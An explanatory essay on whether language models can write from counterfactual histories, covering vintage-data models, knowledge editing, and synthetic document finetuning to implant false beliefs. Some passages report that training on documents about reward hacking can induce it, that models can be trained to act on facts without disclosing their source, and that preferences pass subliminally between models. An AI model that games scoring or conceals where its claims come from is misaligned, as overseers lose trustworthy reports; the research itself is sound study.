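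A fairer comparison would pair an event that happened with a similar one that didn't. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, made such comparisons for past events. They trained a small model with 318 million weights only on classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese scholars until the early twentieth century. They then gave it 92 openings about real events, 92 about invented ones, and 92 that added an invented action to a real event. In one of these mixed openings, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flying.

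The researchers measured perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options. Perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. No complete real opening appeared more than once in the training text, so the model had learned something about which people did which kinds of things, rather than just recognising memorised sentences.

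Those real events were still part of history that the model had read about. Researchers could test foresight by making the same comparison for events after the cutoff. They might give a 1930 model the sentences "Germany invades Poland, 1939" and "Poland invades Germany, 1939". Both sentences use the same words and date, so modern style can't explain a difference in the results. A single pair proves little, since a model could favour one country for many reasons, but a few hundred pairs could show whether a vintage model can predict later events at all.

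### Elections, wars and other accidents

Talkie's own forecasts are entertaining but hard to score. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports an answer that rejected the idea of a second world war because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." The same answer mentioned "smouldering animosities" and possible trouble between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* describes another user's test, in which talkie predicted that there would be a world war in 1936 and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999.

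Each answer is a single sample from the model's distribution. Getting a forecast requires asking the same question a few hundred times and counting how often each answer comes up. Even then, one war isn't enough to judge the resulting probability. If a careful observer in 1930 had put the chance of a world war within ten years at 20%, the outbreak of war wouldn't prove the estimate unreasonable. It takes many forecasts to find out whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. And because talkie's training data includes a little about the Second World War, predicting that war would be only limited evidence that the model can forecast.

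Talkie also described a 2026 in which Europe has a billion inhabitants and is crossed by iron railways, and steamships take ten days between London and New York. Liners in 1930 crossed the Atlantic in about five, so the model predicted slower travel than already existed at its cutoff. Perhaps this is because much of its training text is older than 1930 and it was writing as a Victorian imagining the future. Futurism quotes Duvenaud as saying that, as far as the developers can tell, talkie can't work out its own cutoff date. A vintage model has an implied author too, and when a question gives no date, the model has to infer when that author is living.

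A prompt that opens as a newspaper of December 1930 should help with that, but it can't help with what happened after December. Even on the night of the 1948 election, American journalists couldn't reliably name the winner, and the *Chicago Tribune* wrongly reported that Dewey had won. A model whose training text ends eighteen years earlier could at best give a sensible probability.

More computing power may not change this much. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, cites research showing that language models get worse on text from after their training period and that larger models alone don't solve the problem. It also lists similar projects, including Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers can put the same question to each model in such a family. If the probability the models assign to a war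 in 1939 rises steadily as the cutoff approaches that year, the later text contained warnings. If it jumps only in models trained on text from after the war began, either nobody predicted the war or the models didn't learn from the people who did.

### How people would react to something new

For some questions, a user can put the unforeseeable part in the prompt. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) asked a model trained before COVID-19 how partisans would respond to the pandemic. Because the prompt supplied the pandemic, the model only had to apply to a new case what people had already written about government orders, doctors, business and personal freedom.

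This is close to asking for a doctor's letter from a world without antibiotics, because the prompt states a change and the model has to work out how people would react. But here researchers can compare the model's answers with later surveys. A match would suggest that the disagreement already existed in some form before the virus appeared. Some of the disagreement, though, must have depended on events during the pandemic, such as which politician first supported a particular rule or treatment, and text from 2019 contains no evidence about those events. The test also needs many questions, because a random guess about which of two parties will be more worried is right half the time.

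One sample from the classical Chinese model shows how well this kind of prompt can work stylistically. Chen and colleagues gave it an opening in which the admiral Zheng He returns from his voyage to the western seas with the art of flight. In the model's continuation, the emperor has it tested successfully in the palace gardens, rewards Zheng He with silver, and orders ten flying boats for coastal patrols. The text reads like an entry in a court chronicle, without the wonder at human flight that a modern novel would have. It is easy to believe that a government would immediately think of using a new machine for patrols, though nobody can check whether the court would have reacted this way.

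The same model did much worse when asked what Bitcoin is. It answered that when feudal lords visit the emperor, their pieces of jade must differ in size according to rank. The last character of the modern Chinese word for Bitcoin now means money, but in classical texts it often meant a ceremonial gift such as silk or jade. The full word was absent from the model's training data, so the model based its answer on the character's older meaning.

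The prompt about Zheng He used only ideas found in the model's training data, whereas the prompt about Bitcoin depended on a name that was absent from it. A user who wants a Ming official's opinion of Bitcoin should therefore describe it in terms the official would have understood, such as money that no government issues, with thousands of merchants each keeping a copy of the same account book. The model may still misunderstand, but it will have familiar ideas to reason from.

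A model of old text probably won't indicate that a subject is unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues found phrases of doubt in 8.3% of one model's answers on familiar subjects and only 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. The model had learned this habit from classical texts, where officials often say "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The difference is only suggestive, because the researchers measured it at seven stages of a single training run. But none of the eight models they tested, in three languages, expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar subjects. These were all base models, so chat versions may behave differently.

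### Inventions that nobody had made yet

Inventions should be easier to test than elections because the facts that make them possible don't depend on later accidents. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether talkie can reach ideas from just after its cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. So far they have tried a simpler test, in which they showed vintage models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones.

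The vintage models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoding function. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

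Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, since text from before 1931 explains both subtraction and ciphers, and the prompt supplied the notation. But their measure counts a problem as solved if a model gets it right at least once in 100 attempts. A model with only a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve about 87% of problems by this measure, because $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. A model that tends to copy the example with small changes could produce the minus sign by luck. It would help to know how often talkie made that change and how often it made others.

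A prompt can also reveal more of an invention than it seems to. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould produced something that killed bacteria, so the training text of a model from 1930 may mention penicillin. It can't include how chemists at Oxford turned penicillin into a drug around 1940. Suppose a tester asks the model whether the mould might be useful in medicine, and the model describes roughly what the chemists did. That would be impressive, but the tester picked this observation knowing that it led to a drug. If scientists published a thousand equally promising observations that year, pointing to the right one gives the model about ten bits of information, and much of the achievement of the 1930s was deciding to return to Fleming's observation.

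Researchers can also withhold an idea from a model and test whether the model discovers it. *Nothing from Something* (2026) examines whether language models can discover the number zero. The original training text for two of its models already included zero, so the researchers gave every digit and arithmetic sign a new token with a random starting meaning. This hides the symbol but can't remove whatever the models had already learned about having nothing left.

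### The relativity challenge

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes how this might work. Researchers would keep the theory out of the training data and supply only observations from before relativity and some requirements that any consistent theory must meet. They would then judge whether the model invents principles like Einstein's.

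A present-day model can't take this test, even if someone removes the names from the question. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which an open model with 20 billion weights had to decide which of two explanations had reinterpreted the evidence, in three historical cases and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the names and 48% without them, while guessing would score 50%. Even without the names, it got relativity right every time, because it recognised the expression $(1 - v^2)^{-1/2}$ under any labels.

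The choice of 1911 also matters. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and by 1907 he had proposed the equivalence principle, which holds that someone in a small closed room can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. A model with a good collection of physics journals up to 1911, including German ones, could have been trained on both. Getting from there to general relativity would still be hard, since Einstein needed several more years and a kind of geometry that few physicists knew. But the model would start with the equivalence principle, which some people regard as the decisive idea.

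One of them is Tom Zahavy, whose *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026) argues that language models lack the ability Einstein used to find the equivalence principle. As *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises the argument, Newton's physics did not seriously conflict with observations when Einstein began, so fitting data would not have led to the principle. Zahavy thinks it came from imagining what a person in a falling lift would feel, and that a model without a body can't do the same. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* contrasts this with Max Planck's situation in 1900, when measurements contradicted a definite prediction of classical physics about the radiation from hot objects, and Planck had to add a new possibility to the theory.

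If that contrast is right, Planck's discovery is easier to ask a model for, because the prompt can state a failure that needs an explanation. Michael Hla tried roughly this with GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights that he trained on text from before 1900. He trained it further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning on observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as radioactive decay and the way light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla reports that the model showed glimpses of insight but no sustained reasoning.

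Even the glimpses need some caution, because the prompts point the model to exactly the observations that turned out to matter. Reinforcement learning also rewards better answers, probably by a standard set by someone who knows the later physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that this version of the model scored 0.58 on the project's physics test, and refers readers to a later version for the best result. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how a good physicist of 1900 would have done.

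Leakage is another concern, because the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Hla also trained a stricter version without that text, but the model that scored 0.58 apparently started from the standard one. A few pages from a 1920 physics textbook could explain a glimpse of insight about light. Hla has also released a model whose training text ends just before special relativity. According to *GPT-1905*, that text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not the photon, so the model would suit a test on Einstein's 1905 papers.

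None of this settles the argument with Zahavy. Vintage models fail at much simpler tasks than relativity, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a model needs a body. Old text also contains many descriptions of falling, riding in lifts and being thrown forward in a braking train, and a stronger model might learn enough from them. If a clean model with a cutoff before 1905 proposed the equivalence principle without a hint, that would be strong evidence against his view.

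There may not be enough text from 1911 for such a model. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also proposes giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether they can find simple theories there. Such a world has no textbooks that could leak into the training data, and its designers can make as much data as they like. But the designers decide which laws to hide, so a system that has learned how physicists usually write laws may have an advantage Einstein didn't have.

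### New mathematics

In mathematics, the test can use a model trained on current text. If nobody has proved a theorem, its proof can't have been in the training text, and mathematicians can check the model's answer without waiting for later events.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI says the results without such a proof could contain errors. A Lean proof is strong evidence, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that the result is new. Mathematicians will have to read the arguments in the manuscripts that nobody has translated into Lean, which will take far longer than publishing them did.

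If most of the results survive, they would be good evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange their training data. They would also give context for the vintage models' single-character edits, which come from much smaller models trained on much worse data.

Valid proofs would not be evidence that a model can write from another history. A proof that is valid here is also valid in a world where nobody discovered antibiotics or where everyone counts in nines, and the model can find it without knowing anything about those worlds. Valid proofs may be enough for Wentworth's original purpose of getting research results early. But suppose somebody asks for the 1950 volume of a mathematics journal from a world in which the Second World War never happened. A strong model could make sure the theorems were true. It would also have to decide which problems people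 cared about without years of work on codes, radar and bombs, and which mathematicians had stayed in Göttingen or Warsaw. A proof checker can't verify those decisions.

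## Changing the training data or the model's weights

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. In his 2022 post, Wentworth wrote that a counterfactual query would require changing the system's internals instead, and he mentioned recent work that did this for simple cases. He didn't think such methods could handle anything as complicated as a world where AI never takes over. Researchers have tried changes ranging from rewriting a single stored fact to adding documents to a model's training text.

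Changing the weights intervenes on the model, but not necessarily on the world the model writes about. If someone edits a network so that it puts the Louvre in Rome, the rest of the Europe it describes changes only as far as the network infers the consequences.

### Rewriting one stored fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts so that they could edit them. They gave the model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states as it predicted "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to its representation of the name "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability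 of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

This suggested that parts of the middle layers work like a lookup table. A list of numbers $k$, the key, represents the subject, and a matrix $W$ turns it into another list, the value, which carries what the network has learned about that subject. To make the key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$, Meng and colleagues change the matrix to

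$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary across ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ makes the fraction equal to 1 and gives $v_*$. For any other subject, the fraction determines how much of the change it receives. In the simplest case, where $C$ has no effect, suppose the Louvre's key is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) receives none of the change, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of it.

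An edit therefore spreads to subjects that the network represents similarly, which may not be the ones the new fact would affect in the world. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces the unwanted side effects of editing mainly to such correlations.

In its first tests, the method edited 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 40.4%.

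When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. They warn that an edited model generates plausible new claims without any evidence. The vaccine claim is based on what famous medical researchers do rather than on what Curie, with his training and interests, would have worked on.

### Whether the consequences change too

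If someone edits a model to give a person a new mother, the model's answers about that person's siblings should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such consequences on thousands of edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that relied on related facts the model already knew. A model that failed therefore had the facts it needed but didn't combine them with the edited fact.

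Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the kind of fact. Well-known subjects were especially hard to edit. With the method of Meng and colleagues, the model GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because so many other facts depend on popular subjects. By that standard, antibiotics would be among the hardest subjects to edit. The methods also replace one answer with another, such as Paris with Rome, and it isn't obvious what should replace a discovery that never happened.

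A plain prompt worked better than editing the weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" and left the weights unchanged. On the randomly chosen facts, a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights averaged 82.5% with this prompt, compared with 48.7% after editing. This is probably because the network can use a statement in the prompt while it writes everything that follows, whereas an edit acts mainly when the text names the edited subject.

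This result counts against Wentworth's suggestion, because changing the model's internals was worse at producing consequences than the prompting it was meant to replace. However, the test covers only consequences one or two steps away, and all the models tested are old. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026 (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*).

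### The Louvre in Rome

An edit can also change things it should have left alone. Ideally, we would find these changes by comparing a sentence from the original model with the one the edited model would have written in its place. Sampling a new sentence from each model isn't enough, because the two would differ by chance even without the edit.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, solve this by separating the model from its luck. They describe sampling as adding a random number $u_t(w)$ to the model's score $\ell_t(w)$ for each possible token and picking the highest total:

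$$w_t = \arg\max_w \left[\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\right]$$

If the random numbers added to the tokens' scores come from a Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly the probability the model gives it. Suppose "Paris" scores 2 and "Rome" scores 0, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. Paris wins by 2.3 to 0.9. If an edit to the model changes the scores to 1 and 2, Rome wins by 2.9 to 1.3 with the same random numbers. For a sentence that already exists, the researchers draw random numbers that could have produced it and reuse them in the edited model. This addresses a question of Pearl's third kind, what the sentence would have been if the model had been edited, and the answer depends partly on the choice of Gumbel noise.

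Researchers used MEMIT, a successor to the first editing method, to edit GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. In 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, the edited model wrote Rome 54.6% of the time and still wrote Paris 45.4% of the time. The edit also changed sentences that began like random Wikipedia articles, by about 10% to 15% of their length. This was the most precise result of any method they tried.

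In one original sentence, itself untrue, a Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308. In the edited version, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues regard extra changes like the new founder and date as side effects of the edit or as spurious associations in the model. But a pope is a reasonable founder for a great building in medieval Rome. Whether the new founder is an error depends on how the Louvre came to be in Rome, which the edit doesn't specify.

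### Training on documents about things that never happened

A larger change is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many invented documents that treat a false fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 24 false facts. Three of them were that a golfer had turned down a new league, that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

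For each fact, the researchers started from a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world where the fact holds. A language model used it to write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. For comparison, they edited the weights directly and tried the best of 20 prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible.

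The model trained on cake documents used the false temperature in unrelated work, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Prompted models also applied their false facts in this way, while direct editing mostly failed to produce this effect. When told that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense, prompted models often dropped the claim, but document-trained models mostly kept it. They mostly kept it even when a second model argued against them for several turns, and longer reasoning made little difference.

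Claims that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. The gravity model used the inverse-cube law in physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that anyone can check. Those tendencies might be enough for someone who wants a letter, provided nothing in the letter brings out the wrong one.

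Slocum and colleagues also found a signal inside a smaller model that separated most of its false facts from true ones. It didn't work for the most plausible false facts, such as invented events after the knowledge cutoff. A present without antibiotics would probably be closer to the gravity example than the golf example, because it contradicts so much else the model has learned.

### Training a model to take the prompt as known

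Training a new model for every false fact takes time. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and put each fact in a tag before the documents about it. The trained model should then treat any fact in the tag as something it already knows, even one that wasn't in its training data.

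A response counted as a success only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or prompt as its source. The original model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 9% of simple questions. When it went along with a false fact, it nearly always explained where the fact had come from, much as a model might keep mentioning that people in its imagined country count in nines. After training on 100 facts, the success rate on new facts was 65%, and after training on 10,000 it was 86%. In a separate test, adding more documents about each fact didn't help much beyond about 100 documents per fact. For the regression networks, too, variety in the data mattered more than the amount.

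The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so this is closer to solving new tasks of a familiar kind than to reaching an unfamiliar world. The trained model also abandoned a fact under pressure more easily than models trained on one fact each. Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing it. This raised the success rate further, but they acknowledge that it may only have taught the model not to mention the prompt.

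The researchers also looked beyond the model's answers, counting how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its intermediate states as it answered. These words were about as rare for tagged false facts as for true ones, which suggests that the model wasn't internally representing its answers as false. The result doesn't show that the model had worked out what else would be different if the false facts were true.

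Training on invented documents can also do damage far from the fact in question. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and computed

$$\text{separation} = \overline{p}(\text{"real"} \mid \text{real things}) - \overline{p}(\text{"real"} \mid \text{fictional things})$$

Scores range from 0 for a model that can't distinguish the two to 1 for a model that always can. The model with the tag kept most of its original separation, but models trained on a single false fact lost it. A user who tested only the implanted fact wouldn't notice this.

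Another sign of trouble is that the model brings up its false fact in answer to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues saw this happen, which is why they added the ordinary web pages and put a marker in front of each invented document. In letters from a world without antibiotics, the equivalent would be a doctor who mentions infection while setting a broken wrist in a patient with no wound. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's internal activity enough to reveal the subject, even when the output looks normal.

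### A century from a list of birds

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects that the training examples don't mention. In *Weird Generalization*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on outdated names of birds, and it then answered questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century.

Shifting the model towards writing like someone from the nineteenth century makes all the old names more probable at once, so training can make that one change instead of teaching the model each name separately and leaving everything else as it was. Suppose a writer of that period would use each old name half the time and a present-day writer 1% of the time. Each name then multiplies the odds in favour of the older writer by 50. Ten independent names multiply them by about $10^{17}$, enough to overcome almost any initial preference for the present. Fine-tuning doesn't follow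 this rule exactly, but it puts similar pressure on the weights. In the formula for prompts, fine-tuning moves probability to a different $c$, which then affects answers about everything else.

This works only because the model's training text already connected old bird names with the machines, laws and manners that people of the time wrote about. The names led the model to use that material, but they couldn't have supplied it. If bird lists had been the only surviving documents of the nineteenth century, the model would have had no writing from the period about railways to draw on.

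If someone fine-tunes a model on treatments that doctors would use today if antibiotics did not exist, scanners may disappear from the letters along with the drugs, because the closest match in the training text is probably medicine before the 1940s. The method is promising for a real period, where fine-tuning on period prose already helps with style, but it can change the whole period when the user wanted to change only one thing.

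Such wide effects are not guaranteed either. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The change in outlook was weaker on questions further from the training topics, though it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

### Documents that make themselves true

Developers can also add documents to a model's broader training, before they teach it to be an assistant. So far, much of this work has been about how models behave. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments with documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. None of the documents demonstrated this behaviour, but training on them could increase or reduce it. In May 2026 Anthropic described a related method that teaches models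 the content of the document setting out how they should behave. This improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

The results show that training on a description of a behaviour can change what a model does, even without examples. But training on a description of Claude can also make the description more accurate, which isn't possible for a description of another world. For example, training on a document that says Claude doesn't cheat may make Claude cheat less, but training on a million documents about how surgeons would have managed without penicillin doesn't change how they would have managed.

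Early training might still have an advantage over fine-tuning, because the model would have less contrary knowledge to overwrite. To use early training properly, though, developers would also have to remove text that depends on antibiotics, even where it never names them, and then decide what should replace it.

### Where the invented details come from

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to make these decisions. They ask whether the length of the year would change under their law of gravity, or whether some mechanism would preserve it. The universe context answers such questions, so the documents agree with one another, but they would agree even if whoever wrote the context had answered wrongly.

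Suppose invented letters are meant to show how worried doctors would sound without antibiotics. The context's guess is typically off by 3 points, and individual letters vary around that guess by 2 points. The average of $n$ letters is then typically off by

$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{2^2}{n}}$$

With one letter this is about 3.6, and with 40,000 letters it is 3.0. The extra letters increase the model's confidence in the guess without making the guess more accurate. If 25 authors each wrote a context and their errors were independent, the 3 would shrink to 0.6. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because the authors all grew up with antibiotics, and models that write contexts were all trained on text by people who did.

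Invented documents, like novels about other worlds, can reveal that their writers live in our world. Slocum and colleagues found that their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

Less visible habits may pass into the new model too. *Subliminal Learning* (Willison, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model with a fondness for owls wrote lists of numbers. Another model, fine-tuned on those lists, then named the owl as its favourite animal instead of the dolphin. This may not happen with every pair of models. Still, if lists of numbers can carry a preference for owls, a model's letters may still carry traces of our world after every mention of antibiotics has been removed.

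Invented documents can still be useful. If a pharmacologist knows that certain infections would be one grade more severe in the imagined world, thousands of documents can teach a model to reflect this in hospital budgets, school rules and family letters without stating it each time. That may well produce better writing than a sentence in the prompt. But the documents also pass on their authors' mistakes.

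### Data from a world that runs

Sometimes nobody has to guess, because a computer can run the other world. Take a planet on a circular orbit under the inverse-cube law, with the strength of gravity set so that one orbit still takes a year. Multiply its speed by $s$. After $t$ years, its distance from the sun, relative to the original distance, is

$$\frac{r}{r_0} = \sqrt{1 + 4\pi^2 (s^2 - 1)\,t^2}$$

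If the planet moves 1% too fast ($s$ = 1.01), after ten years it is about nine times as far from the sun as it was at the start. If it moves 1% too slowly, it falls into the sun in less than fourteen months. Under our own law of gravity, a planet that moves 1% too fast drifts about 4% further out and comes back.

Nobody would be alive to write textbooks in that world unless something else kept the planets in place. Someone inventing a textbook could leave this out, but a simulation would produce the unstable orbits even if its programmer never thought about stability. A model trained on records of those orbits would be learning from evidence about the other law. The regression networks learned from this kind of data, because each set of numbers followed its rule.

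Chess with the knights and bishops swapped is a richer example. GPT-4 did little better than guessing when it judged openings in this game. Somebody could ask a model to invent a manual of openings for it and train another model on the manual, or have programs play a million games under the altered rules and train a model on the moves. The game records would contain openings that work, including some that no author would have thought of. Networks have learned to play decent chess from lists of moves alone, so they could probably learn this version too.

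The games would show how those programs play, but not which openings people find beautiful or what a tired player tends to overlook. People could play the altered game and write about it, which would produce real documents from a small, slightly different world. But the players would have grown up with ordinary chess, and their articles would probably compare the two games for years.

### What a whole society would need

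Parts of a simulation of a world without antibiotics already seem feasible. A model of disease could estimate how many people die of pneumonia, and an economic model could estimate what hospitals spend. But producing a letter written in that world would require simulating people, and nobody has rules for how people behave that are as exact as the law of gravity or the rules of chess.

Language models could play the doctors and patients. Infections would then kill at the right rate, and the simulated doctors would have to respond to deaths that nobody had written into a story. This could reveal consequences the designers had missed, such as which wards fill up first. But the doctors' reactions would still come from text written in our world, and simulated people can be unreliable even in familiar situations, as Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers were when buying groceries.

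In the letter example, the disease model can supply the higher severity but not the direct effect of doctors becoming used to death, unless somebody builds that in or the simulated doctors develop it as real ones would.

The simulation would also need a starting point and many runs. If it began in 1928 without Fleming's mould, it would have to simulate about a century of politics, migration and science. Small accidents would make the runs diverge, so a single run would produce only one possible history and the letters people wrote in it. Anyone who could do all this would already have the program Wentworth described and wouldn't need the language model.

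The designers could test the simulation by starting it in 1830, running it to 1900 and comparing its letters with those that doctors actually wrote before antibiotics existed. They would have to avoid using those letters to build their simulated doctors. This would be a better test than leaving antibiotics in and checking whether the simulation produces letters like ours. That check could expose a bad simulation but can't confirm a good one, because $W$ is 0 when antibiotics are present and every value of $b$ passes.
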